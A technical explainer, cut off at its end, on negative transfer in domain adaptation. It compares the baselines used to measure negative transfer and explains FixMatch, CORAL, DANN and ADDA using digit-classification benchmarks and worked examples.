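# Negative transfer under large distribution shift: when domain adaptation does worse than training on the target alone

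## What is negative transfer, and against which baseline is it measured?

Domain adaptation is a branch of machine learning that deals with a mismatch between the data a model learns from and the data it has to work on. Suppose a developer wants a model to read handwritten digits on scanned forms and has labels for only a handful of scans, but also has access to tens of thousands of labelled photographs of house numbers. The photographs are the source domain, and the scans are the target domain. A domain adaptation method trains on both, in the hope of producing a classifier that reads the scans better than one trained without the photographs.

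Negative transfer occurs when using data from a source domain makes a model perform worse on the target domain. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) credits Rosenstein and co-workers with the first experiments on it, in 2005, but the term had no exact definition for more than a decade afterwards. The literature has used at least four different baselines to decide what counts as worse, so the same accuracy can be a success against one baseline and a failure against another.

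### How two domains can differ

Formally, a domain is a probability distribution over pairs of an input X (here an image) and a label Y (here a digit from 0 to 9). The source has the distribution P_S(X, Y) and the target has P_T(X, Y). The two distributions can differ in several ways.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation of input to label, P(Y | X), stays the same. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) built a clear example in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*. They took MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits on a plain background, and blended each digit into a patch cut from a colour photograph by setting every pixel to the absolute difference between the two. Each digit keeps its label, and people can read it almost as easily as before. A network trained on the plain digits classified only 57.5% of the blended ones correctly, against 98.9%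 for a network trained on labelled blended digits. Natural pairs of datasets differ in more ways at once. *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017) notes that SVHN, a set of house numbers cropped from Google Street View, differs from MNIST in its coloured backgrounds, images with several digits and extreme blur.

Under label shift, the classes occur in different proportions, but each class looks the same in both domains. For example, a source might contain equal numbers of every digit, while the target consists of the first digits of house numbers, where 1 is far more common than 9. A classifier that has learned equal proportions will label too many ambiguous digits as 9. In the extreme case, some source classes do not occur in the target. Cao, Ma and colleagues (2018) studied this case with objects in *Partial Adversarial Domain Adaptation*, where the source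 might contain televisions, chairs and mugs, and the target only chairs and mugs.

Conditional shift is a change in P(Y | X) itself, so that the same image should get a different label. In parts of Europe people write a 1 with a long upstroke, and an American reader may well read it as a 7. A model trained on American 7s would learn a rule that is wrong for these European 1s, and more American data would not correct it. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018) created conditional shift artificially in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* by giving each source image a fixed probability of having its label replaced with a random one. With ten digits and a corruption rate of 0.7, about 37% of the source labels remain correct, because 30% are not replaced and in another 7% the random label happens to be the right digit.

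### Which target data the developer has

Unsupervised domain adaptation uses labelled source data and only unlabelled target data. Semi-supervised domain adaptation adds a few labelled target examples, perhaps one to twenty-five per class. Without the source data, this second setting is ordinary semi-supervised learning, with a few labels and many unlabelled images from a single domain.

These three settings developed as separate fields with separate benchmarks, and few algorithms had been tested in more than one before *AdaMatch* (Berthelot, Roelofs and colleagues, 2021) compared five algorithms in all three using the same code. Its results are unusually helpful here because they include the accuracy of the same algorithm on the same digits with and without source data.

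### Four baselines

The four baselines differ in the data that go into them.

| Baseline | Labelled source data | Labelled target data | Unlabelled target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only model | all | none | none |
| Few-label classifier | none | a few | none |
| Target-only learner | none | a few | many |
| Fully labelled ceiling | none | all | none |

The source-only model is a classifier trained on the source and applied to the target unchanged. Most papers on unsupervised adaptation start from this baseline, which shows whether the adaptation step achieved anything. Some authors also define negative transfer by it. For Cao and colleagues, negative transfer occurs when an adapted learner does worse than a classifier trained solely on the source domain. *Iterative Collaborative Source-free Adaptation for Unseen Face Forgery Detection* (2026) still uses the term this way, for cases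 where a detector of faked faces scores lower after adaptation than before it. This baseline cannot show whether the developer needed the source at all, because both sides of the comparison depend on source data.

The simplest baseline that doesn't use the source is the few-label classifier, which is trained only on the labelled target examples. Ganin and Lempitsky ran a small test of this kind on traffic signs, using 1,280 labelled real photographs across 43 classes. Their method, with synthetic signs as the source, reached a much lower error than a model trained on the real data only. They left a thorough check for later work. The few-label classifier is a rather lenient baseline because it ignores unlabelled target images, which nearly everyone who has a few labelled ones also has in large numbers. If only the adaptation method uses them, a gain credited to the source may come from the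 unlabelled images.

The target-only learner, the hardest realistic baseline to beat, trains on the few labelled and the many unlabelled target examples. A domain adaptation method's only advantage over it is access to the source data.

The fully labelled ceiling is a model trained on the target with every label revealed. Papers often call it "train on target" or "target only" in their tables, which makes it easy to confuse with the target-only learner, although the ceiling can be much more accurate when labels are scarce. Ganin and Lempitsky used it as an upper bound and reported how much of the gap between the source-only model and the ceiling their method closed. From SVHN to MNIST, accuracy was 59.2% for the source-only model, 71.1% for the adapted model and 99.5% for the fully labelled model, so adaptation closed about 29% of the gap. This percentage does not show what accuracy a developer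 could have reached with, say, fifty target labels.

An adapted model can also beat the ceiling, the model trained with full supervision on the target. *Source Data-absent Unsupervised Domain Adaptation through Hypothesis Transfer and Labeling Transfer* (2020) reports this when the source was MNIST and the target was USPS, both sets of handwritten digits. This is probably because MNIST is much larger than USPS, and a small target set leaves room for improvement even when fully labeled. Some papers also compute the ceiling differently. Berthelot and colleagues train their "oracle" on all labels from the source and target together.

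### Why the target-only learner is strong: pseudo-labelling and consistency training

A few dozen labelled images look like a hopeless basis for a classifier, and until about 2019 they mostly were. Two techniques changed this.

Pseudo-labelling uses the model's own predictions as training labels. If the model assigns a high enough probability to some class for an unlabelled image, the training procedure treats that class as the true label. The danger is that the model also trains on its confident mistakes.

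Consistency training instead assumes that a small distortion does not change what an image shows. It feeds the model two versions of one unlabelled image and penalises the model when its answers differ.

Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, combined the two in a method that has since become a standard baseline. At each training step it takes 64 labelled images and 448 unlabelled ones. The labelled images contribute an ordinary classification loss. Every unlabelled image goes through the model first in a weakly altered version, shifted by up to an eighth of its width or height (and, except for house numbers, sometimes mirrored). If the probability of the most likely class is at least 0.95, that class becomes the pseudo-label. The model must then predict the same class from a heavily distorted version of the image. In symbols, the loss on the unlabelled images is

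$$\ell_u = \frac{1}{\mu B}\sum_{b=1}^{\mu B} \mathbb{1}\big(\max(q_b)\ge\tau\big)\; H\big(\hat q_b,\; p_m(y\mid \mathcal{A}(u_b))\big)$$

where μB is the number of unlabelled images in the step, q_b the model's class probabilities for the weakly altered image, q̂_b its most likely class, τ the threshold of 0.95, 𝒜(u_b) the heavily distorted image and H the cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far a prediction lies from a label. The indicator 𝟙 equals one when the image passes the threshold and zero otherwise.

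Much of the benefit comes from the distortion. A model trained on the same easy version of an image that produced its confident prediction would learn almost nothing. Training it to give that prediction for a harder version extends what it has learned from clear images to unclear ones. Few images pass the threshold early in training, and more do as the model improves, so the method starts with easy cases without anyone having to sort them.

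On SVHN with 25 labels per class, Sohn and colleagues measured an error of 20.2% for pseudo-labelling alone and 2.5% for FixMatch. With only four labels per class, FixMatch's error was still about 4%, compared with 42.6% for MixMatch, a strong method from the year before. This result depended on which images were labelled, with a standard deviation of about two points over five draws. With another way of choosing the distortions, the average error rose to 7.7% and the standard deviation to 7.7 points.

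The approach also breaks down when there are too few labels. Berthelot and colleagues ran an extended version, FixMatch+, which also corrects the proportions of the predicted classes, on five digit datasets without any source. Average accuracy was 51.5% with one label per class, 94.8% with five and 98.3% with ten. A source that helps greatly with one label per class can therefore add almost nothing with ten.

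### The formal definition

Wang and colleagues set out to replace the loose description of negative transfer with one that a researcher can measure. Write S for the source data and T for the target data, both labelled and unlabelled. Write A for a learning algorithm, so that A(S, T) is the classifier it produces from both datasets and A(∅, T) the classifier it produces with no source data. The risk R of a classifier is its expected loss on examples from the target distribution. Negative transfer occurs when

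$$R(A(S,T)) > R(A(\varnothing,T))$$

and the difference between the two sides, R(A(S, T)) − R(A(∅, T)), is the negative transfer gap. If the loss simply counts mistakes, risk is one minus accuracy, and the gap becomes the accuracy of the algorithm without the source minus its accuracy with the source. Above zero, the source hurt. An algorithm that reaches 80% without the source and 74% with it has a gap of +6 points.

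Using the same A on both sides of the comparison is difficult in practice, because many adaptation methods cannot run without two domains. Wang and colleagues' main test case was DANN, a method that trains features from which a second network cannot tell an image's domain. For the no-source version, they gave DANN the few labelled target images as its "source" and the unlabelled target images as usual. This learner uses only target data, but it is probably not a strong one. Both groups of images come from the same distribution, so DANN has little to align, and it learns much less from the unlabelled images than pseudo-labelling would.

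The sign convention varies between papers. *When to Transfer* (2025) uses a "transfer gain", the error without the source minus the error with it, which is positive when the source helps. The same paper describes the gap of Wang and colleagues as negative when the source hurts, although they define it as positive in that case. The baseline varies too. *Bayesian Meta-Learning with Expert Feedback for Task-Shift Adaptation through Causal Embeddings* (2026) cites Wang and colleagues' definition but compares every transfer method with one common predictor trained only on the target task. This common baseline cancels when one subtracts the negative transfer of one method from that of another, whereas separate baselines for each algorithm do not. *Proxy-informed Bayesian transfer learning with unknown sources* (2024) uses a less closely related Bayesian definition, which counts transfer as positive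 when the source data yield information about the process that generated the target data, and as negative otherwise.

### Two definitions that Wang and colleagues rejected

It may seem odd to tie the definition to one algorithm. A more natural question is perhaps whether the source is harmful as such, whatever method one uses. This suggests comparing the best that anyone could do with the source and the best that anyone could do without it:

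$$\min_{A} R(A(S,T)) > \min_{A'} R(A'(\varnothing,T))$$

Wang and colleagues show that this inequality can never hold. If A₁ is the algorithm that does best without the source, a second algorithm can accept both datasets, discard the source and run A₁ on the target data, with the same risk as A₁. The best algorithm with access to the source does at least as well as this second one, so the left side can't exceed the right, and negative transfer would not exist under this definition.

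The argument is sound, but it proves that a good algorithm exists without showing how to find it. The developer has only a few target labels with which to decide whether to discard the source data. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2024), in *Help Me Help You*, study how closely a learner can match an oracle that always ignores the worse of the two datasets. Training one predictor on each dataset and choosing between them by cross-validation on target data can fail to match the oracle, and so can training a single predictor on the pooled data. Other procedures do match it without advance knowledge of how the domains relate, but most are so far theoretical, which means practical algorithms can still do worse because of source data that an ideal algorithm would ignore.

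The other rejected definition keeps a specific algorithm on the left and puts the best possible target-only learner on the right:

$$R(A(S,T)) > \min_{A'} R(A'(\varnothing,T))$$

Wang and colleagues raise two objections. First, nobody can compute the right side of the inequality, even with a labelled test set, because it refers to the best of all conceivable algorithms. Second, the definition can count a weakness of the algorithm as negative transfer. A mediocre algorithm that ignores the source entirely does worse than the best target-only learner, so it satisfies the inequality although nothing has been transferred. Comparing the same algorithm with and without the source data avoids this, because nothing else differs between the two runs.

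### What the definition leaves out

Because of that choice, a method can pass the test and still be a poor one to use. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how far the verdicts can differ. A post office has 60,000 labelled photographs of house numbers, 50 labelled scans of forms and 10,000 unlabelled scans, and it has set aside 1,000 more scans for testing. Its engineers train five classifiers and count how many test scans each one classifies correctly.

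| Classifier (invented figures) | Training data | Correct out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only model | photographs | 620 |
| Adaptation method | photographs and all scans | 740 |
| Same method without the source | all scans | 700 |
| Target-only learner with pseudo-labels | all scans | 930 |
| Fully labelled ceiling | all scans, every label revealed | 980 |

The adaptation method gains 12 points over the source-only model and covers a third of the distance to the ceiling. A paper that printed only these rows would report a clear success. The negative transfer gap is 70 − 74 = −4 points, which is also favourable because this algorithm does better with the photographs than without them. Yet the post office would do 19 points better if it deleted the photographs and trained the pseudo-labelling learner on its own scans. If the same method had reached 780 without the source, the gap would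 have been +4 and the test would have caught the problem. Whether the test catches the problem therefore depends on how well this particular algorithm works alone.

Real measurements follow the same pattern. One of the five algorithms that Berthelot and colleagues ran was MCD, an adaptation method that uses the disagreement between two classifiers on target images as its measure of the distance between domains. With ten labels per class and no source, it averaged 78.4% over the digit datasets. With a source added it averaged 80.6%. Its gap is −2.2 points, so it passes. FixMatch+ with the same ten labels and no source reached 98.3%, almost 18 points more than MCD with its source. (With 25 labels per class MCD fails even its own test, falling from 93.0% to 89.9% when the source comes in.)

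Ranking methods by their gaps can be misleading. In the same figures, FixMatch+ went from 98.3% without a source to 98.5% with one, a gap of only −0.2 points. MCD has a more favourable gap because its weak baseline leaves it more to gain, so judging by the gap alone would make it look like the better transfer method.

A favourable gap does not prove that the source is related to the target. *Semi-Supervised Noise Adaptation* (2026) uses a "source" made of random noise, sorted into arbitrary classes that each stand for one target class. With a few labelled and many unlabelled target examples, training with the noise beat plain training on every dataset. The noise contains no information about what the target classes look like. It may act as a kind of regularisation, and real source data may owe part of their benefit to the same effect.

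Two separate questions therefore need two separate numbers. The gap of Wang and colleagues is the right measure of whether the source data damaged a given algorithm, because it isolates the effect of the source. A researcher who wants to know why transfer fails should start there. To decide whether to deploy the resulting model, the developer has to compare it with the best target-only learner they have actually trained. This is a modest version of the second definition that Wang and colleagues rejected, with the best of all algorithms replaced by the best of those tried. The change answers their first objection, because the baseline can now be measured. Their other objection still stands, since harm caused by a weak algorithm may be attributed to the source data. That matters little to someone choosing a model, because a weak algorithm is a bad choice whatever the cause.

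### Why the gap looks favourable when there are no target labels

In unsupervised domain adaptation this definition is nearly useless, because the adapted model has to do worse than chance before the gap turns positive. The no-source baseline, A(∅, T), learns from unlabelled target images alone. Even if it grouped the images perfectly by digit, it could not tell which group is "3". If it assigned the ten names to the groups at random, one group on average would get its correct name, so with equally common digits its expected accuracy would be 1/10. For K equally common classes it would be 1/K.

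The results of Wang and colleagues fit this reasoning. On photographs of office objects in 31 categories, where chance is 3.2%, their gaps imply target-only accuracies between about 2.5% and 4%. Under their heaviest corruption of the source, DANN classified only 12.9% of the images correctly in one task, too few to be useful, but it still beat the target-only baseline by 9.7 points (a gap of −9.7). Accuracies below chance are rare but do occur. MCD scored 7.3% on SVHN, where chance is 10%, after training on MNIST and ten labelled house numbers per class.

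This is a good reason for papers on unsupervised adaptation to fall back on the source-only model, which is then the developer's only serious alternative. Comparing against it can also reveal failures that the gap misses. In the digit experiments of Berthelot and colleagues, MCD averaged 52.1% accuracy without any target labels, while a model trained with source labels alone, which used the target images only to adjust its normalisation statistics, averaged 62.5%. MCD was some 42 points above chance but ten points below the simpler model, so a developer would have done better to leave the adaptation out.

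Even that comparison needs labels for the test images. Benchmarks have these labels and hide them only during training. Zhang and colleagues point out that nobody can compute the gap in real use without target labels.

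## How do CORAL, DANN and ADDA adapt a model?

An image classifier turns pixels into a list of numbers, called features, and then uses the features to choose a class. CORAL, DANN and ADDA have no target labels, so they use unlabelled target images to align the features, which means changing them until source and target examples have similar feature distributions. They do this in the hope that a classifier trained on the labelled source will then work on the target too.

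The methods date from 2014 to 2017, but researchers still use them. *EmoPhone* (2026), a dataset of phone and wearable-sensor recordings for recognising emotional states, includes DANN, ADDA and the neural-network version of CORAL among its benchmark models.

### CORAL: giving the source the target's correlations

CORAL (correlation alignment) corrects the output of the feature extractor and leaves the extractor itself unchanged. *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (Sun, Feng and Saenko, 2015) based it on the covariance matrix, a table of the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair of features. The covariance of two features is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Their 2016 chapter, *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, gives the example of Western films, in which most people wear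 hats, so a feature that responds to heads will often be high when a feature that responds to hats is high. CORAL transfers such correlations from the target features to the source features.

The method first normalises all features to mean 0 and variance 1. Write C_S for the covariance matrix of the source features and C_T for that of the target features. CORAL then looks for a matrix A that solves

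$$\min_A \; \lVert A^\top C_S A - C_T \rVert_F^2$$

Here AᵀC_S A is the covariance matrix of the source features after multiplication by A, and ‖·‖²_F (the squared Frobenius norm) is the sum of the squares of all entries of a matrix. When both covariance matrices are invertible, A = C_S^(−1/2) C_T^(1/2) brings this sum to exactly zero. The procedure has three steps:

1. Whitening: multiply the source features by C_S^(−1/2). They are now uncorrelated and have variance 1 in every direction.
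2. Re-colouring: multiply the result by C_T^(1/2), which gives the source features the covariance matrix of the target.
3. Training: fit an ordinary classifier to the transformed source features with their original labels, and apply it to the unchanged target features. Sun and colleagues used a linear support vector machine.

To compute the matrix roots, CORAL splits a covariance matrix into its eigenvectors (directions in which the data vary without correlation) and its eigenvalues (the variance in each direction). *The CORAL+ Algorithm for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of PLDA* (2018), which applies the method to speaker recognition, writes this as C = QΛQᵀ, with the eigenvectors in Q and the eigenvalues on the diagonal of Λ. The root C^(−1/2) is then QΛ^(−1/2)Qᵀ, so only the eigenvalues change.

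### A two-feature example

Take the post office again, with photographs of house numbers as its source and scanned forms as its target. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier uses only two features, the brightness of the digit's stroke and the brightness of the background. In the photographs the two have a correlation of 0.6, because sunlight brightens both. In the scans the correlation is −0.6, because a higher contrast setting on the scanner darkens the ink and lightens the paper. The covariance matrices are

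$$C_S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C_T = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.6 \\ -0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both matrices have the eigenvectors (1, 1), along which the two features rise together, and (1, −1), along which one rises as the other falls. The photographs have a variance of 1.6 along (1, 1) and 0.4 along (1, −1). For the scans, these variances are swapped.

Whitening divides the part of each photograph's features that lies along (1, 1) by √1.6, about 1.26, and the part along (1, −1) by √0.4, about 0.63. Re-colouring then multiplies the (1, 1) part by 0.63 and the (1, −1) part by 1.26. Together the two steps halve the first part and double the second, which corresponds to

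$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & -0.75 \\ -0.75 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

For example, a photograph of a 3 might have features (2, 1), meaning that its stroke is two standard deviations brighter than average and its background is one standard deviation brighter. Whitening moves these features to about (1.98, 0.40), and re-colouring then moves them to (1.75, −0.25). The photograph keeps its label of 3, and the classifier trains on points whose features have the same correlation as those of the scans.

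This exact calculation is rarely possible with real features. In one of the tasks that Sun and colleagues timed, the source had 795 images with 4,096 features each. So few images can't vary in 4,096 independent directions, which means the covariance matrix has no inverse. Sun and colleagues derive an exact solution for such cases, but for speed and stability their algorithm adds 1 to every diagonal entry of both covariance matrices before taking the roots. The algorithm takes four lines of MATLAB and ran in under a minute on a laptop.

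The shortcut makes the alignment approximate. In the two-feature example, it would change the correlation of the photographs from 0.6 to about 0.07 instead of −0.6. But Sun and colleagues found almost the same accuracy whether they added 1, added a smaller constant, or added nothing and used the exact solution. This is probably because thousands of correlated features have a few main directions with variances far above 1, where the added constant matters little.

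Whitening both domains would also make their covariance matrices equal, but Sun and colleagues argue that this fails because source and target data usually vary in different directions. They also tried re-colouring the target with the source covariance, which was less accurate than moving the source to the target. This may be because the classifier then no longer trains on features with the target's structure.

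### Deep CORAL: the same idea as a training loss

The original CORAL can only apply a linear transformation to finished features. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, turned the covariance difference into a loss, so that a neural network can learn features whose covariances already match:

$$\ell_{\text{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{4d^2}\,\lVert C_S - C_T \rVert_F^2, \qquad \ell = \ell_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{CORAL}}$$

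Here d is the number of features, and C_S and C_T are the covariance matrices of those features for the source and target images in the current batch. The term ℓ_class is the classification loss on the labelled source images, and λ sets the weight of alignment relative to this loss. In the two-feature example, the matrices differ by 1.2 in two of their four entries. The squared differences add up to 2.88, and dividing by 4 × 2² = 16 gives a loss of 0.18.

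A single network processes both domains, so training changes the source and target features together. The classification loss is necessary because the network could otherwise reduce the CORAL loss to zero by mapping every image to the same point, which would make classification impossible. Without the CORAL loss, the domains drift apart. When Sun and Saenko trained on Amazon product photographs and set λ, the weight of the CORAL loss, to zero, the covariance distance to webcam pictures of the same kinds of objects grew to more than 100 times its value under joint training.

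λ has no standard value. Sun and Saenko chose it so that the two losses were about equal at the end of training. *Towards Whole-Study Screening for Congenital Heart Disease in Fetal Ultrasound* (2026), which uses the CORAL loss to adapt a screening model to sites with other scanners and patients, keeps it at 10 throughout training.

Both versions of CORAL match only second moments, which are averages of products of two features. A feature that is +1 or −1 with equal probability has mean 0 and variance 1, and so does a feature that follows a standard normal distribution. The CORAL loss between the two is zero, although their distributions are very different. Under Deep CORAL, even the means can differ without adding to the loss, because the covariance formula subtracts each batch's mean.

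### DANN: training against a domain classifier

DANN (domain-adversarial neural network) replaces the covariance matrices with a second classifier, which learns to predict an image's domain from its features. If a good domain classifier can do no better than guess, the two feature distributions must be alike in every way it can detect. DANN therefore tries to match the whole distribution, not just its covariance.

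The network has three parts. The feature extractor G_f, with weights θ_f, turns images from both domains into features. The label predictor G_y, with weights θ_y, assigns a class to the features. The domain classifier G_d, with weights θ_d, predicts whether they come from the source or the target; later papers usually call it the discriminator. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, the full account of the method that Ganin and Lempitsky had introduced, give an objective that can be written in short as

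$$E = \overline{L}_y^{\,S} - \lambda\left(\overline{L}_d^{\,S} + \overline{L}_d^{\,T}\right)$$

Here L_y is the classification loss of the label predictor and L_d is the loss of the domain classifier. A bar with S means the average over the labelled source images, and a bar with T means the average over the unlabelled target images. The first term depends on θ_f and θ_y, and the terms in brackets depend on θ_f and θ_d. Every image has a known domain, so the domain loss can be computed without class labels.

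Training looks for weights θ_f and θ_y that make E small and weights θ_d that make it large. The domain loss enters with a minus sign, so a larger E means a more accurate domain classifier. For the feature extractor the same minus sign has the opposite effect: it lowers E by producing features on which the domain classifier does badly. With a learning rate μ, each training step updates the weights as follows:

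$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial\theta_f} - \lambda\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial\theta_f}\right), \qquad \theta_y \leftarrow \theta_y - \mu\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial\theta_y}, \qquad \theta_d \leftarrow \theta_d - \mu\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial\theta_d}$$

Apart from the minus sign in front of λ, this is ordinary gradient descent. Ganin and Lempitsky obtained the sign by placing a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. The layer passes features on unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradients by −λ in the backward pass. The rest of the training can then use standard software.

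Another example with invented numbers shows what λ does. Suppose that increasing one weight of the feature extractor makes the features depend more on how colourful the background is. A unit increase lowers the label loss by 0.3, because colour helps a little with the photographs, and lowers the domain loss by 0.5, because scans have no colour. With λ = 1, the combined gradient is −0.3 + 0.5 = +0.2, so the training step reduces the weight and the features depend less on colour. With λ = 0.4, the gradient is −0.3 + 0.2 = −0.1, so the step increases the weight and the features depend more on colour.

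Ganin and colleagues raise λ gradually, because the signal from an untrained domain classifier is mostly noise. In their image experiments it follows

$$\lambda_p = \frac{2}{1+\exp(-10\,p)} - 1$$

where p goes from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. The weight is 0 at first, about 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 halfway through. The domain classifier itself learns at full speed from the beginning.

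Ganin and colleagues tested DANN on a small artificial problem. The source domain was 300 points in two interlocking half-moons, one for each class. They made the target domain by drawing new points in the same way and rotating them by 35 degrees. An ordinary network separated the source classes but misclassified part of the target. DANN classified every point in both domains correctly, without any target labels.

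### ADDA: a separate encoder for the target

DANN uses a single network to extract features from both source and target images. Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation*, point out that this can make training difficult, and they propose ADDA, which has a separate feature extractor (or encoder) for each domain. M_s is the source encoder, M_t is the target encoder, C is the classifier, and D is the discriminator, which outputs the probability that features come from the source. ADDA trains these networks in stages.

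**Pre-training.** The source encoder and the classifier train on the labelled source images with the ordinary classification loss:

$$\min_{M_s,\,C}\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x_s,y_s)}\big[\log C_{y_s}(M_s(x_s))\big]$$

where C_{y_s} is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class y_s. After this stage the source encoder and the classifier no longer change.

**Adversarial adaptation.** The target encoder starts as a copy of the source encoder. Two updates then alternate. The discriminator learns to separate source features from target features, and the target encoder learns to produce features that the discriminator takes for source features:

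$$\min_{D}\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{x_s}\big[\log D(M_s(x_s))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x_t}\big[\log(1 - D(M_t(x_t)))\big]$$

$$\min_{M_t}\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{x_t}\big[\log D(M_t(x_t))\big]$$

(The paper prints the last minimum over both encoders, but its text holds the source encoder fixed.)

At test time, a target image goes through the target encoder and then through the classifier from the pre-training stage, which was not trained on any target images.

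ADDA's loss for the target encoder comes from generative adversarial networks, where one network learns to imitate a fixed set of real images. In ADDA, the fixed source features take the place of the real images. Tzeng and colleagues prefer this loss to gradient reversal because a discriminator often becomes accurate early in training, and the reversed gradient then almost vanishes. If the discriminator gives a target image a probability of 0.01 of coming from the source, then with a standard sigmoid output the gradient that trains the encoder is proportional to 0.01 under gradient reversal and to 0.99 under ADDA's loss. The practical benefit is less certain, because Ganin and Lempitsky had tried a similar loss in place of gradient reversal and saw no significant improvement.

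Separate encoders give ADDA more freedom but less protection against mixing up classes. In DANN, the shared feature extractor must keep classifying source images correctly, which also constrains the target features. ADDA's target encoder is trained only on a loss from the discriminator, which doesn't reward keeping the 3s apart from the 8s. Its class information comes entirely from starting as a copy of the source encoder, and Tzeng and colleagues warn that without careful initialisation it can quickly reach a useless solution.

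The result also depends on the size of the discriminator. Choi, Rodriguez and Young (2024), in *An In-Depth Analysis of Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation for Digit Classification*, reimplemented ADDA and first tried a discriminator with 100 units in each hidden layer to save time. It performed poorly, so they went back to the original 500.

### What each method aligns

| Method | What it makes similar | What alignment changes | When the classifier trains |
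|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | covariances | source features only, through one matrix | after alignment |
| Deep CORAL | covariances | one network for both domains | during alignment |
| DANN | whole feature distributions, as far as the discriminator can tell | one network for both domains | during alignment |
| ADDA | whole feature distributions, as far as the discriminator can tell | target encoder only | before alignment |

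In their basic form, these methods do not use target labels, so most papers have tested them as unsupervised domain adaptation. A fair comparison with a target-only learner requires semi-supervised versions, because that learner has a few target labels.

### Adding a few target labels

For DANN and Deep CORAL, the usual change is to add the labelled target images to the classification loss and leave the alignment loss as it was. Wang and colleagues write the new classification loss for DANN as the sum of two averages:

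$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLF}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x_l,y_l)\sim T_l}\big[\ell(C(F(x_l)),y_l)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(x_s,y_s)\sim S}\big[\ell(C(F(x_s)),y_s)\big]$$

where T_l is the set of labelled target images, S the source data, F the feature extractor, C the classifier and ℓ the loss on one image.

Because each domain has its own average, the few target labels carry as much weight as all the source labels together. With 50 labelled scans and 60,000 photographs, one scan counts as much as 1,200 photographs. Saito, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-supervised Domain Adaptation via Minimax Entropy*, reach a similar balance by making every labelled batch half source images and half target images.

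Other papers pool the labelled target data with the source data. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Transfer for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2021) does this for DANN and similar methods in its comparison, and Ganin and colleagues added 430 labelled photographs of traffic signs to a training set of 100,000 synthetic ones. If batches are drawn at random from such a pool, the target labels have little influence. In the post office's case, only about one in 19 batches of 64 labelled images would contain a scan. Two papers that report results for "semi-supervised DANN" may therefore have used quite different algorithms.

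Even balanced batches may not remove the source's advantage. Saito and colleagues treat the classifier's weights for each class as a prototype, a point in feature space that represents it. They argue the prototypes stay close to the source features because the vast majority of labelled examples come from the source.

The original CORAL is easy to extend to labelled target data. It leaves the target features unchanged, so the classifier can train on labelled target examples together with the re-coloured source examples. ADDA is harder to extend because its classifier is fully trained before adaptation starts. One could include the labelled target images in pre-training, or add a classification loss for them during adaptation, which would correct the target encoder directly. Tzeng and colleagues ran ADDA only without target labels, so their paper doesn't show which option is better.

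### The assumption that all three share

All of these methods assume that once the features are aligned, the decision rule learned on the source also fits the target. Write f for the features of an image. The risk of a classifier C on the source and on the target is then

$$R_S = \mathbb{E}_{f\sim P_S(f)}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_S(y\mid f)}\big[\ell(C(f),y)\big], \qquad R_T = \mathbb{E}_{f\sim P_T(f)}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_T(y\mid f)}\big[\ell(C(f),y)\big]$$

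The source and target risks are certain to be equal if the features have the same distribution in both domains, P_S(f) = P_T(f), and the labels have the same distribution given the features, P_S(y | f) = P_T(y | f). DANN and ADDA try to meet the first condition, CORAL tries to meet part of it, and all three assume the second.

The original papers make this assumption more or less openly. Sun and colleagues expect a classifier trained on the re-coloured source features to work well on the target. Tzeng and colleagues reason that the source classifier can be used for both domains once the two encoders produce similar distributions. Ganin and Lempitsky say that matching features would give the same accuracy on the target as on the source under covariate shift. However, covariate shift has to hold for the features, not just for the images. A photographed 3 and a scanned 8 are different images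 with different labels, but if a feature extractor maps both to the same point, the classifier must get one of them wrong.

Wang and colleagues put the assumption behind DANN in a stricter form. For every source image x_s there must be a target image x_t such that

$$P_S(Y\mid x_s) = P_T(Y\mid x_t) = P(Y\mid F(x_s)) = P(Y\mid F(x_t))$$

Every source example has to carry useful information about the target. A photograph that has a wrong label, or is of a kind that never occurs among the scans, does not, but alignment still matches it to some scan.

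The theory that inspired DANN contains the same assumption. Ganin and colleagues start from a theorem by Ben-David and co-workers that limits the target error of a classifier. Leaving out terms that shrink as the samples grow, it reads

$$R_T \le R_S + d_{\mathcal H} + \beta$$

where d_H measures how well a classifier from the chosen family can tell the two domains apart, and β is at least the lowest joint error that a single classifier from that family can reach. DANN's label loss lowers R_S and its domain loss lowers d_H. No part of its objective lowers β, and Ganin and colleagues note that the theorem promises a low target error only when β is low. Estimating β requires labels from both domains. In the semi-supervised version, the few labelled target images are the only training data that show whether the source rule fits the target.

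## What do the digit experiments show?

Most of the digit experiments use MNIST, USPS and SVHN. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits. USPS contains digits from postal envelopes, also in greyscale but in smaller images of 16 by 16 pixels. SVHN contains house numbers, with 73,257 training digits and 26,032 test digits. Its images have colour, blur and neighbouring digits, and a digit may be lighter or darker than the wall behind it. A network can therefore assume that bright pixels belong to the digit on MNIST and USPS, but not on SVHN.

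### A corrupted source: SVHN to MNIST

Wang and colleagues measured the negative transfer gap with SVHN as the source and MNIST as the target. They used half of MNIST, 35,000 images, for training and the other half for testing. Every method received all the training images without labels, plus labels for at most three images per class, 30 in all.

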